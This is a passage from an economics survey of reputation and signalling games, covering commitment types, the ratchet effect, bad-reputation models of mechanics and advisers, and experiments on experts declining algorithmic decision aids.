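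Vong shows that this advantage can depend on consumers knowing exactly what results a committed firm would produce. If they expect a committed firm to satisfy 91% of customers, no ordinary firm can match that record, because full effort produces only 90%. In the long run an ordinary firm's results reveal its type, and a very patient firm is back to at most 1.75. Any overestimate has the same effect, but a small one takes a long time to matter. By the measure of evidence used earlier, it would take nearly 8,000 sales for consumers' belief that an always-working firm is committed to fall from 50% to 1%, so only an extraordinarily patient firm has much to lose.

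### Imitating a good type or escaping a bad one

In these models, the ordinary sender wants receivers to mistake it for a better type, whereas the competent firm in Mailath and Samuelson's model wants to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. A weak incumbent's behaviour reveals nothing about its type as long as it successfully imitates a tough one, but a competent firm's results keep giving customers evidence about its type. A record of good behaviour can therefore mean that the sender is a good type or merely that it still has a long future to protect.

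The results of the imitation models depend largely on commitment types, whose behavior no incentive explains. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) examines which results remain without them. In each period a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. A trusted seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is the hidden cost of effort. Every type has a positive cost, so every type is tempted to cheat. Buyers trust only if they expect high effort with probability at least γ.

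If buyers knew the cost, the most a patient seller could earn would be 1 − θ. If it could commit, it would promise high effort just often enough to keep the buyers' trust and earn 1 − γθ. Pei proves that with hidden costs, the highest equilibrium payoff of a patient seller is

(1 − γθ) · (1 − θ₁) / (1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. The table gives the results for three types when γ = 1/2.

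| Seller's cost of effort | Highest payoff if buyers know the cost | Highest payoff if the cost is hidden | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Every type of seller gains from keeping its cost secret except the lowest-cost type, which has no better type to imitate. The share of low-cost sellers does not affect these limits if the seller is patient enough. As the lowest possible cost approaches zero, all types can come close to their commitment payoffs, so a nearly incorruptible type can replace a committed one.

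A high-cost seller gains from secrecy only if it can cheat buyers repeatedly without using up its reputation. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, it can do this because the lowest-cost seller sometimes cheats too. One betrayal therefore does not prove that the seller has a high cost, and the seller can rebuild its reputation with high effort. In the best equilibria, the middle type in the table provides high effort about 44% of the time, cheats 44% of the time and is not trusted for the remaining 11%.

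Pei's result describes the seller's best outcome but does not guarantee it. In another equilibrium, buyers never trust the seller, who earns nothing. Adding commitment types would not rule this out, because a buyer who refuses to deal never sees how the seller would have behaved. The chain store does not have this problem, since it wants entrants to stay away.

### A reputation for acting at the right time

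A sender often needs a reputation for responding correctly to circumstances that receivers cannot see. A state that wants to deter attacks must fight when someone attacks and hold back otherwise. If outsiders see only how often it has fought, they cannot tell whether a state that fights half the time is punishing attackers or fighting at random, and only the first policy deters attacks.

*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) shows when a record of actions is enough. In its example, the defender gets a private signal of whether the current opponent attacked, which is correct with probability p. After a peaceful signal, the defender earns 1 by holding back and x by fighting. After a hostile signal, it earns y by holding back and 0 by fighting. Both x and y lie between 0 and 1, so fighting always lowers the defender's short-run payoff.

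Two defenders fight equally often. One fights after a hostile signal and holds back after a peaceful one, earning 1 + 0 over the two occasions. The other does the opposite and earns x + y. If x + y is below 1, a defender that has to fight a certain number of times to keep up its record prefers to do so after attacks. Opponents can work this out, so the record deters them. With p = 0.9, y = 0.5 and x = 0.3, a patient defender earns at least 0.9 in every equilibrium, the same as if it could commit.

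If x is 0.8 instead, the defender prefers to fight on the wrong occasions. Opponents then do not see its fights as punishment, and when commitment types are rare, the defender earns close to 0.55, which it could get without a reputation. The favourable result also requires that opponents not give too much weight to a commitment type that fights equally often but at random.

This is a single-crossing condition in which the signal the defender sees takes the place of a type. Fighting must be relatively more attractive after one signal than after the other. Luo and Wolitzky apply the same idea to repeated signalling games in which the sender draws a new type each period and receivers never learn the old ones. Under a similar condition on payoffs, a patient sender can still build a reputation for sending higher signals when its type is higher.

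### Laboratory tests

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt 1988) adapted the chain-store game to lending. A borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to lend, and the borrower then repaid or defaulted on any loan. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but a small, known share earned more by repaying. Lenders preferred a repaid loan to no loan, and no loan to a default, and later lenders saw what had happened to earlier ones (Schmidt 1994, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*). The theory predicts that borrowers who earn more by defaulting will still repay at first, then default increasingly often towards the end.

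After many repetitions of the eight-round game, people played roughly this way. The main difference was that borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would be rational if lenders believed that 17% of borrowers would want to repay, in addition to the share the experimenters had created. They called this extra belief a "homemade" prior. In the chain-store example, raising the prior from 0.1 to 0.27 would keep out every entrant except the last, so a modest homemade prior can prolong imitation considerably.

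Changing the payoffs tests the theory harder, because its predictions about mixing are often counterintuitive. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the lending game and varied what borrowers could earn. They got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt with the original payoffs, but when the payoffs changed, behaviour shifted systematically in the opposite direction to the prediction. Homemade priors could not explain this shift, and Neral and Ochs's data also implied a prior of a different size.

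Schmidt later fitted several modified theories, including versions with homemade priors, to the data from both experiments. Some explained the departures within one experiment well, but different designs needed modifications of different sizes. The lending experiments therefore support the general pattern of early imitation and late default much better than they support the exact probabilities.

Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested the chain-store game itself in 1994, with eight entrants. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, report that its players generally built reputations but departed from several specific predictions. Half of the inexperienced weak incumbents who had not yet given way still fought the second-to-last entrant.

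Tingley and Walter used the same payoffs at Princeton but varied the horizon, with incumbents facing either four or eight entrants. Participants played the sequence four times, and one third of incumbents were tough. A weak incumbent earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for sharing and 70 for fighting. Compared with sharing, a fight therefore lost it 90 points, while deterring one later entrant gained it 140. Incumbents said what they would do before learning whether the entrant had come in, so the experiment recorded plans to fight even when nobody entered.

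With eight potential entrants, theory predicts that a weak incumbent would fight any of the first three that entered, so all three stay out. After that, about 36% of potential entrants should enter as long as the incumbent has never given way. With four potential entrants, mixed strategies should begin immediately, with the same 36% entry rate.

But more than 80% of first entrants came in when the game had four entrants, and the rate in the game with eight was statistically indistinguishable. Most weak incumbents gave way to the first entrant in both versions. Weak incumbents fought that entrant 24 percentage points less often in the longer game, although theory predicts they should fight more. With practice they fought early entrants more often, but after four sequences about half still gave way at the start of the longer game.

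Play came closer to the theory in the middle of the game. The rate of entry against incumbents who had never given way fell, and in the longer game it settled near the predicted 36%. Near the end, weak incumbents again departed from the prediction, this time by fighting too often. Most of those who had kept up a reputation defended it until the second-last entrant. Tingley and Walter suggest that this mistake was hard to notice because it reduced the incumbents' payoffs only slightly.

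Playing more than once made a large difference. When other participants played the game only once, weak incumbents chose to fight just 8% of the time. In the repeated games, incumbents who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more afterwards, because entrants avoided incumbents who had fought every time. However, increasing the number of encounters from four to eight did not have the predicted effect.

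The average fighting rates partly reflect differences between people rather than mixing. Many weak incumbents either fought regularly or gave way regularly, and nearly half never tried to build a reputation. One advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time".

Simple learning algorithms have trouble with mixing too, even in one-shot signalling games. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four methods that adjust each player's strategy step by step towards higher payoffs. When the game had a single equilibrium, either separating or pooling, and every player had a strictly best choice in it, all four methods reliably found it. When the only equilibrium was semi-separating, three never settled on it, and the fourth did so only from some starting points.

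## When showing one's type does harm later: hidden effort and bad reputation

In the chain-store game, a weak incumbent imitates a tough one because later entrants leave a tough incumbent alone. If later receivers instead treat a high type worse than a low one, strong senders have a reason to imitate weak ones. For example, if a factory worker on piece rates doubles her output, the firm may cut the rate the following month. If she expects this, she works more slowly than she could. Economists call this the ratchet effect because good results push targets up.

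The problem was familiar in planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its plan received a harder one the next year. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 as a game between a planner and a firm with hidden productivity. The planner revises the firm's incentive scheme after seeing its first results, so it must weigh the output a scheme produces now against the information it reveals about the firm's productivity.

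### A worker who hides her ability

Suppose a firm employs a worker for two periods. The firm sets the pay in each period, and the worker can accept it or leave and earn nothing. Measured in money, the effort of producing standard output is 10 for an ordinary worker and 4 for an able one. For high output, it is 18 and 7. Able workers are rare, so the firm pays 10 for standard output, which is just enough to keep ordinary workers. An ordinary worker then breaks even, and an able one gains 6.

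The firm offers 17 for high output in the first period to find out who is able. An able worker who accepts nets 10, which is 4 more than she would net from standard output. But the firm then knows her type, and in the second period it pays her only 7 for high output, just enough to cover her effort. She loses the 6 she would have earned by hiding her ability, so she reveals it only if 4 ≥ 6δ, or δ ≤ 2/3.

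| Able worker's choice | First period | Second period | Total if δ = 0.5 | Total if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her ability | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hides it | 6 | 6 | 9 | 11.4 |

The firm could offer a larger bonus. With δ = 0.9, the bonus must be at least 5.4, which raises the pay for high output to 18.4. An ordinary worker can then also profit by producing high output once, netting 0.4, and quitting when the firm cuts her pay. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole, who studied the problem in 1988, called this strategy "take the money and run". Any bonus above 5 attracts ordinary workers, so no bonus fully separates the types when δ is above 5/6. In a single period, any bonus between 0 and 5 would separate them.

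Laffont and Tirole allowed any form of contract and let ability vary continuously. In their model, no first-period scheme separates all the types. Even when the firm is only slightly unsure of the worker's ability, its best scheme leads many types to pool.

A firm can avoid the problem by promising at the outset to pay slightly more than 13 for high output in both periods. An able worker then nets slightly more than 6 per period and has no reason to hide her ability. An ordinary worker would lose almost 5 per period by copying her. The promise must be binding, because once the firm knows that the worker is able, it would like to cut her pay to 7.

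Competition can have the same effect. If high output is worth 19 to any employer, a rival will bid up to 19 for it. An able worker can then net 12 in the second period even if her first employer knows exactly what she can do, so she gains nothing by hiding her ability. Competition protects her less if her skill is useful only to her present employer.

### Experiments on the ratchet effect

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and Chinese managers play a game between firms and planners. Each firm knew its productivity, and the planner set a target after seeing the firm's output. The managers had faced this situation in their work. Play moved toward an equilibrium in which productive firms hold back their output to match that of unproductive ones.

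Students and managers both approached the pooling equilibrium gradually and never fully reached it. Multiplying the payments by five significantly increased strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, rather than in neutral language, made the managers play more strategically but had very little effect on the students. Professional experience therefore seems to have helped mainly when people could recognise the situation. As in the limit-pricing experiments, participants had to learn how much their choices revealed.

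*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested competition as a remedy. It found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. When workers outnumber jobs, no rival employer is bidding for an able worker, but competition still helps because a worker who hides her ability risks losing her place to one who shows it. Hiding it benefits her only if she keeps the job.

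### The mechanic nobody hires

In the ratchet effect, the sender hides her type because the receiver would use the information against her. Future play can also do harm when the receiver would reward a good sender for revealing her type. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a case in which a good sender's concern for her reputation destroys all the gains from trade.

The sender is a car mechanic who meets a new customer each period. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic shares her customers' interests, while a bad one replaces every engine. Customers know which repairs the mechanic has made, but not which ones the cars needed. The right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and a good mechanic, and the wrong one is worth −2 to each. If the customer stays away, both get 0. Wolitzky sets out the following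 argument in a lecture.

1. In a single visit, a good mechanic makes the right repair. A bad one is wrong half the time, so hiring her is worth −0.5 on average. A customer therefore hires the mechanic if he thinks she is good with probability at least 1/3.
2. With repeated visits, her record matters. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement halves the odds that she is good. If customers start out 99% sure that she is good, they are 44% sure after seven replacements in a row and 28% sure after eight. The eighth drives them away. A single tune-up, in contrast, proves that she is good.
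3. Suppose she has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car also needs one. If she replaces it, she earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. If she does a tune-up instead, she loses 2 now but earns 1 from every later visit. The tune-up is better for her if −2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 3/4.
4. The customer can work this out. After seven replacements, he expects a good mechanic to do a tune-up whatever the car needs, which is also worth −0.5 to him on average. He stays away however much he trusts her.
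5. The seventh replacement now drives customers away, so the mechanic faces the same temptation after six. The argument repeats back to the first customer, who does not hire her either.

A less patient mechanic does far better. With δ = 0.7, she stays honest throughout and loses her customers only if the first eight cars all need new engines, which has a probability of 1 in 256. With δ = 0.8, a 1% chance that she is bad is enough to keep anyone from ever hiring her. In the chain-store game, by contrast, slight doubt about a patient incumbent's type raised its profits.

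Randomising does not help the good mechanic, because customers hire her only if a good mechanic is honest often enough, and when she is, each engine replacement must substantially lower their trust. The result also holds if the bad mechanic earns money from each engine she replaces and acts on that incentive instead of following a fixed rule.

The complete collapse also depends on the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without it, customers occasionally hire the mechanic in some equilibria. But if proving that she is good brought her much more business, she would again be tempted to do needless tune-ups. Customers must therefore hire her only rarely even when they know that she is good, and her average payoff approaches zero as she becomes more patient.

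### Which markets are at risk

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) looked for the features of the mechanic's game that produce this result. Customers can stay away, and then the mechanic cannot show what she would have done. Every service that would attract customers can also look like the work of a bad type. The mechanic can avoid looking bad by doing something less useful. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine suggest that consulting a doctor or a stockbroker can have these features, as can a government's decision to ask the International Monetary Fund for help.

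The result no longer holds if the mechanic can signal her type separately from the repair. Ely and colleagues let her give away money publicly. In one equilibrium, a good mechanic does this in the first period, customers conclude that she is not the bad type, and she can be honest from then on. This costly signal works in their model because the bad mechanic always follows her fixed rule. A bad mechanic who responded to incentives might copy a small gift.

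The collapse could also be avoided if customers believed that some mechanics were honest whatever their incentives. If at least a third of mechanics in the example were incorruptible in this way, customers would always come, even if everyone else replaced every engine. But when both incorruptible and bad mechanics are rare, the incorruptible ones must vastly outnumber the bad ones to prevent the collapse, because an ordinary good mechanic still wants to distinguish herself from the bad ones.

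Shortening the record does little to solve the problem. In the example, customers who could see only the last seven repairs would never learn enough to leave, so a good mechanic could be honest, but a bad one could go on replacing engines forever. *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) shows that when customers see only recent periods, no length of memory gives them useful information without also tempting the mechanic to be dishonest. Reputation is useless when memory is short, and a longer memory brings back the bad reputation through an "echo", in which customers stay away after bad signals and their absence leads later customers to stay away too.

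Ely and Välimäki found that long-term customers can avoid the losses. For example, the owner of a taxi fleet might accept a poor repair now to keep a good mechanic for later, but a one-time customer has no reason to. Whether this works depends on what the sender is hiding. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert*, a 2025 seminar paper, considers recommenders who differ in expertise, so an uninformed one cannot imitate an informed one. The uninformed recommender's concern for reputation never benefits the consumer, and if it is strong enough, the market can break down completely, even when the consumer is long-lived.

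### Advice that looks biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, described a similar problem with advice two years before the mechanic model appeared in print. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is the wrong policy. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken, only so that the policy maker will listen to her later.

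In the model, an adviser gives advice in two periods. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always pushes for the same decision. Advice affects payoffs only through the decisions it influences. For example, an investor's adviser may secretly want to sell him a particular asset. Her information is correct three times in four, the investor initially thinks she is equally likely to be good or biased, and a biased adviser always says "buy".

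If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does well, the investor's belief that she is good falls from 50% to 43%. If the asset does badly, the belief falls to 20%. If she advises against buying, the belief rises to 100% however the asset performs. A good adviser who has favourable information must therefore choose between helping the investor now and being more influential next time.

The adviser in this example has only a modest incentive to lie. She tells the truth until the second decision matters to her about 12 times as much as the first. Beyond that point, she sometimes advises against buying when she should recommend it. Morris shows that if the second decision matters enough, the first period's advice conveys nothing. Advisers who also hope for promotion or further work have more reason to protect their reputations. Career concerns also lead advisers who want to look well informed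 to repeat what everybody expects.

A stronger wish to separate therefore leads to complete pooling, which does not happen when the signal is itself costly. In Spence's market, a high type can always study longer if a larger prize tempts low types to copy her. A false "don't buy" hurts a good adviser only because the investor believes it. As good advisers say it more often, the investor gives it less weight, so saying it hurts them less. If the investor let the adviser choose how much to invest, a good adviser could prove her type by investing less than a biased one would be willing to.

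Morris identifies two ways the investor can benefit from judging his adviser on her record. A biased adviser may moderate her advice to protect her reputation, and the investor may learn whom to trust. However, he loses the honest advice that good advisers suppress. If good advisers still tell the truth, he gets the benefits without this loss. If the first period's advice conveys nothing, he loses the honest advice and gets neither benefit.

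Morris's result also depends on the adviser having imperfect information that she cannot prove. If she were always right, or could show her evidence afterwards, the investor could treat any false statement as proof of bias, and a strong enough concern for reputation would keep her honest. A longer horizon has mixed effects, because an honest adviser would eventually earn a good reputation anyway, but a patient one also loses little by lying to earn it sooner.

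Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested this reasoning with 80 students in Indiana. An expert knew which of two projects was better and recommended one to a client, who could take either or choose an outside option that paid the expert nothing. Unbiased experts earned the same from both projects, while biased experts earned twice as much from project A as from project B.

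When clients knew that the expert was unbiased, experts recommended B in 10% of the cases where A was better. When the expert was equally likely to be biased or unbiased and clients could not tell which, unbiased experts recommended B in 51% of these cases. Biased experts also lied more when clients could not identify them, wrongly recommending A 56% of the time, compared with 41% when clients knew about the bias. Clients accepted 52% of recommendations for A and 72% of those for B, and appear to have discounted advice to choose B less than they should have.

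These results support Morris's account of why honest experts avoid suspect advice. They do not test his account of future play, because partners changed after every round and the penalty for looking biased was immediate.

### Does a visible record do harm in practice?

In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) had a long-run player meet a series of short-run players and varied whether the short-run players could see her past choices. Reputation could help the long-run player in some versions of the game and harm her in others.

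Being observed seldom did harm, and where theory predicted a benefit, the actual benefit was smaller. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, players usually acted on that concern. The mechanic's story requires the opposite, because a good mechanic must knowingly do the wrong repair for one customer to impress the next. If most people will not do that, customers have no reason to stay away and the unravelling does not start.

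The experiment therefore gives little support to the prediction that a visible record destroys trade. It does not refute the logic of Ely and Välimäki's model, because their good mechanic is willing to impose a loss on a customer for the sake of her own future income. Unbiased experts in Indiana also gave bad advice about half the time when it helped them make a sale. People may be more willing to mislead a partner for an immediate gain than for a better reputation later, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

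Evidence from real garages is also mixed. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent undercover researchers to garages with a test vehicle, some posing as one-time customers and others as likely repeat customers. Garages often made unnecessary repairs and missed necessary ones, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service. It also did not cause the collapse that the mechanic model predicts, but a garage that hopes to see one customer again has less reason to prove itself than one whose repairs every future customer can see.

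### When a future encourages honest signals

Whether future dealings encourage a sender to reveal her type depends partly on who gains from the information. The maker of a good product wants buyers to recognise its quality because satisfied buyers come back and pay her. An able worker with a single employer does not want her ability recognised, because the employer takes the gain by lowering her pay. In a competitive labour market, the same output would reveal the same ability, but the worker would keep enough of its value to want to show it.

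The revealing action must also be useful to the receiver. An able worker's high output is useful, so her firm loses when she hides her ability. In contrast, customers would reward the mechanic for being good, but the action that proves it is a needless tune-up. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, a competent firm proves itself by satisfying its customers, so its wish to look different from a bad type improves the service.

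California's vehicle emission inspections show how these conditions can vary within one market. Thomas Hubbard found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate among all its customers. These incentives help drivers by discouraging inspectors from failing cars just to sell repairs. But drivers may reward leniency as readily as accuracy, and the people who breathe the exhaust do not choose the inspector. An expert who consults a diagnostic tool may face a similar conflict if clients value the better diagnosis but see her use of the tool as a sign of weak skills.

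## Experts who decline a decision aid: a direct test of repeated against one-shot play

Software can now diagnose many problems better than some of the experts who consult it. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) asked whether able experts decline such a tool to avoid looking unskilled, and whether they do so only when clients can return. Their second experiment comes close to a direct test of how the prospect of future rounds affects costly signaling. It varies the number of rounds still to come while the hidden type, the expert's ability, stays fixed, whereas in the Oxford trust game the hidden type was the sender's horizon.

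### A market in which clients cannot see ability

Erlei and Meub study a credence good, a service whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using it, because only the seller knows what they needed. Three experts compete for three clients over many rounds. In each round, a client has a major problem with probability 0.4 and a minor one otherwise. A major treatment solves either problem, but a minor treatment solves only a minor one. The client gains 150 if the problem is solved and nothing otherwise. Clients see which treatment they got and whether it worked, but not whether they needed a major one.

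One expert, the high type, diagnoses correctly 75% of the time. The other two, the low types, are right 50% of the time. Everyone knows these figures, and clients can recognise each expert from one round to the next, but nobody tells them which one is the high type. Each client sees only his own results.

A major treatment costs the expert 60 and sells for 100. A minor one costs her 20, and she can charge 40, 60 or 80 for it. Clients see her prices and can work out which treatment earns her more.

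| Price of a minor treatment | Expert's margin, minor and major | What a self-interested expert does | Client's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 and 40 | Always sells the major treatment | 50 |
| 60 | 40 and 40 | Follows her diagnosis | 57 from a high type, 40 from a low type |
| 80 | 60 and 40 | Always sells the minor treatment | 10 |

At a price of 60, the expert earns the same either way, so she has no reason to go against her diagnosis. Her ability matters to the client only when she follows that diagnosis. But an expert chosen at random then gives him 40 + 17 × 1/3 = 45.67, less than the 50 he gets from one who always sells the major treatment. In theory, all three experts therefore charge 40 and ignore their diagnoses, so the types pool. A client prefers an honest diagnosis only if 40 + 17μ is at least 50, where μ is his belief that the expert is a high type, so μ must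 be at least about 0.59.

After ten rounds, the experts can rent an algorithmic decision aid that raises either type's accuracy to 90%. It costs 10 per round, and the expert's prices automatically rise by the same amount, so her clients pay for it. Clients can see which experts have rented the aid. An honest expert who uses it is worth about 57 to a client, whatever her ability.

### Why declining could show skill

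The aid raises what a low type can offer from 40 to 57 but adds nothing to a high type's offer, because her gain in accuracy is worth only about as much to the client as the fee. Declining the aid therefore worsens only the low type's service, by 17. This is single crossing again, except that here the sender signals by going without something instead of paying for it.

If clients trusted the aid completely, declining it would still attract no clients, since even a client certain of the expert's high ability would be indifferent. But an expert can rent the aid and then ignore or misread it. Suppose that only low types rent, and that clients put the chance of this happening at w. A renter's offer is then worth 57 − 27w to clients, and they prefer an expert who declines if they believe that expert is a high type with probability at least 1 − 27w/17. At w = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.52.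 In the second experiment, Erlei and Meub also raised the fee to 12. An expert with the aid then offers at most 55, so a client who recognises a high type would prefer that she work without it.

As a comparison, some experts in the first experiment could buy training instead of the decision aid. Training cost the same and also gave 90% accuracy, but it replaced the expert's original ability. Clients then have no reason to care which type she was before, so both types should invest.

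### How long a low type could imitate

A low type might decline the aid too, hoping to pass for a high type. To do this convincingly, she has to charge 60 and follow her own diagnoses, and her clients will see the results.

| Client's result | Client's payoff | Probability with a high type | Probability with a low type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor treatment fails to solve a major problem | −60 | 10% | 20% |
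| Major treatment, needed or not | 50 | 45% | 50% |
| Minor treatment solves a minor problem | 90 | 45% | 30% |

A failed treatment halves the odds that the expert is a high type, a major treatment lowers them by a tenth, and a successful minor treatment raises them by half. On average, each visit to a low type lowers the log odds by 0.070. A client who starts with a 0.8 probability that the expert is a high type therefore takes about 15 visits to a low type to fall to 0.59, and the game has 15 rounds left when the aid appears.

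A client who starts with a belief of 0.6 can lose confidence after a single bad result. A failed treatment lowers his belief to 0.43, and even a major treatment lowers it to 0.57, just below the threshold. A high type produces one of these results 55% of the time, so this client would often leave even a high type after one visit.

Erlei and Meub simulated both starting beliefs and concluded that clients' learning limits imitation. This limit is weak, however, if declining the aid makes a strong first impression. A low type can keep up the imitation for less time if she copies the high type's prices but always sells the major treatment to avoid failures. She then never produces the best result, so a client who expects this trick would lower his belief that she is a high type from 0.8 to below 0.59 after two visits.

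### No clean separation, even with a future

The most efficient outcome would be for the two low types to rent the aid and the high type to decline it. Erlei and Meub find no stable equilibrium of this kind under repeated play, with one exception. If only the high type declined, clients would recognise her and she would take the whole market, so a low type would gain, at least temporarily, by declining too. The exception is when every client already goes to the high type, and the outcome survives then only because the low types are indifferent between renting and declining.

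In some other stable outcomes, one low type rents the aid and serves clients who want a safe choice, while the other two experts decline. In others, only the high type rents it, which is the least efficient arrangement. This can happen when clients learn slowly and the high type starts with few clients.

To predict that high types will decline more often, Erlei and Meub rely partly on a model of limited reasoning called level-1 thinking. Each expert assumes that the other two choose at random, and picks her best response to that. A high type then almost always declines. A low type's choice depends on her exposure time and on α, the share of clients who would choose a lone expert with the aid over two without it. If each expert starts with one client, a low type rents the aid when

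α ≥ (13ρ − 1) / (9 + 3ρ),

where ρ is the exposure time as a share of the remaining rounds. If clients would expose her after three of the 15 rounds, she rents as long as 17% of clients prefer the safe choice. If exposure takes 12 rounds, the figure is 82%, and if it takes all 15, every client must prefer it. With a starting belief of 0.8, this model therefore predicts that low types will usually decline as well, and the types will pool. It predicts separation only if clients learn faster or are less impressed at the start.

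### One round left

In the one-shot condition, the aid appears when only one round remains, so clients have no use for anything they learn. Erlei and Meub assume that clients know there is one high type and look for her among the experts who declined the aid. If two experts rent it and one declines, clients believe the one who declined is the high type and all go to her, since she offers 57 and an expert with the aid offers 55. If one rents and two decline, clients give each of the two a 1/2 chance of being the high type. Each then offers an expected 48.5, so all clients go to the expert with the aid. In both cases, the expert who does the opposite of both rivals gets every client. If all three do the same, they share the clients equally.

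Suppose each rival rents with probability p. The expert can then expect the following share of the clients:

- If she rents: p²/3 + (1 − p)².
- If she declines: p² + (1 − p)²/3.

The two expressions are equal only when p = 1/2. She should decline the aid when p is above 1/2 and rent it when p is below. Her ability does not appear in either expression, so both types should rent half the time. Low types would then use the aid too little and high types too much.

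Erlei and Meub conclude that only mixed equilibria exist, but their payoffs also support others. Suppose one expert does the opposite of the other two. She gets all the clients and cannot do better. Neither of the others would gain clients by switching, because the remaining expert would then be the odd one out and get them all. Every such outcome is therefore an equilibrium, though a weak one. In one of them, only the high type declines and the clients' inference is correct, so separation is possible in the one-shot game. However, three anonymous experts have no obvious way to agree on who should differ, so the symmetric solution is a natural prediction.

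That solution has a more serious problem. If both types rent at the same rate, declining reveals nothing about type, so a client who applies Bayes' rule would still believe that a lone expert without the aid is a high type with probability 1/3. Her offer is worth 45.67 to him, compared with up to 55 for an offer from an expert with the aid. He therefore chooses an expert who rented the aid unless he thinks it has more than about a 44% chance of being wasted. In that case, an expert who declines never wins a client, so every expert should rent.

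The 50% prediction thus depends on experts expecting clients to be naive and to take a lone refusal as proof of skill, however often low types also refuse. Erlei and Meub state part of this condition when they apply the prediction only to experts who believe that declining will change clients' minds enough. But an expert who believes this and expects everyone to randomise must also think that clients misread the market.

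### The two experiments

The first experiment recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They played 25 rounds in groups of six. From round 11, half of the groups could rent the aid and the other half could buy training. The second experiment recruited 312 people from another online pool and offered only the aid. Some groups again played 15 rounds with the aid available, while others played only one, with that round's earnings multiplied by four.

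In the second experiment, groups in both conditions first played the same ten rounds. The one-shot condition therefore removed future interaction between clients and experts, but clients still had impressions of the experts from the earlier rounds.

The table shows how many experts rented the aid in round 11, with counts worked out from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| Experiment and rounds to play | High types who rented | Low types who rented | Gap |
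|---|---|---|---|
| First, 15 rounds | 56% (14 of 25) | 84% (42 of 50) | 28 points |
| Second, 15 rounds | 52% (13 of 25) | 90% (45 of 50) | 38 points |
| Second, 1 round | 66.7% (18 of 27) | 79.6% (43 of 54) | 13 points |

With 15 rounds ahead, high types were much less likely than low types to rent the aid, as the signalling account predicts, and the second experiment reproduced this result with new participants. Training purchases did not differ between types. About 80% of experts bought training at first, and an average of 64% did so over the 15 rounds. The overall rental rate for the aid was also 64%, so experts as a group did not avoid the algorithm.

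The prices are consistent with this. High types charged the honest price of 60 in 49% of rounds when they declined the aid, but in only 20% when they rented it. When they rented it, they charged 80 in 61% of rounds. High types who declined and charged 60 also attracted more clients, a pattern that did not appear with training or among low types. This suggests that some clients had begun to tell good experts from bad, although the estimate comes from a three-way interaction and is only just significant.

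Other results fit the theory less well. Before the aid appeared, experts chose the price of 80 most often, although theory predicts 40. Over the whole experiment, those who charged 80 sold a minor treatment for 40% of the problems they had diagnosed as major, compared with 11% or 12% at the other prices. A failed treatment could therefore reflect dishonesty as easily as poor skill, so treatment results are weaker evidence of ability than the table of outcomes implies. After ten rounds, high types attracted no more clients than low types.

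Renting the aid did not generally win clients either, which may explain why experts used it less than they should in theory. In the first experiment, the gap between types persisted, with high types renting in 45% of rounds and low types in 73%. In the second, it narrowed, mainly because low types gave up the aid. They may have been imitating high types, but Erlei and Meub suggest the higher fee or the different participants as possible reasons.

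### What experts and clients believed

After the second experiment, participants stated their beliefs and earned more for accurate answers about what others thought. Most experts expected renting the aid to make clients more confident in an expert's ability, whereas high types who declined in order to look able should have expected clients to read a refusal as a sign of skill. With 15 rounds to play, 80% expected renting to raise clients' confidence. In the one-shot condition, 60% did, and 36% expected it to lower their confidence.

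In the repeated condition, 51% of clients said that an expert who rented was more likely than average to be a high type, 32% said less likely, and 17% thought that renting revealed nothing. But when experts were asked which type was more likely to rent, 59% named the low type and only 6% the high type. Many experts therefore expected clients to draw the wrong conclusion.

It was indeed wrong. In round 11 of the repeated condition, 12 of the 17 experts who declined the aid were high types (71%), compared with 13 of the 58 who rented it (22%). A client who knew these rates would have valued an honest expert without the aid at 52. If he shared the average client's view that experts ignore the aid about 30% of the time, he would have valued an expert with the aid at about 48. In the one-shot condition, only nine of the 20 who declined were high types. Clients there estimated that experts ignore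 the aid only 22% of the time, and at that rate an expert with the aid was the better choice, worth about 50 against 48 for one without it.

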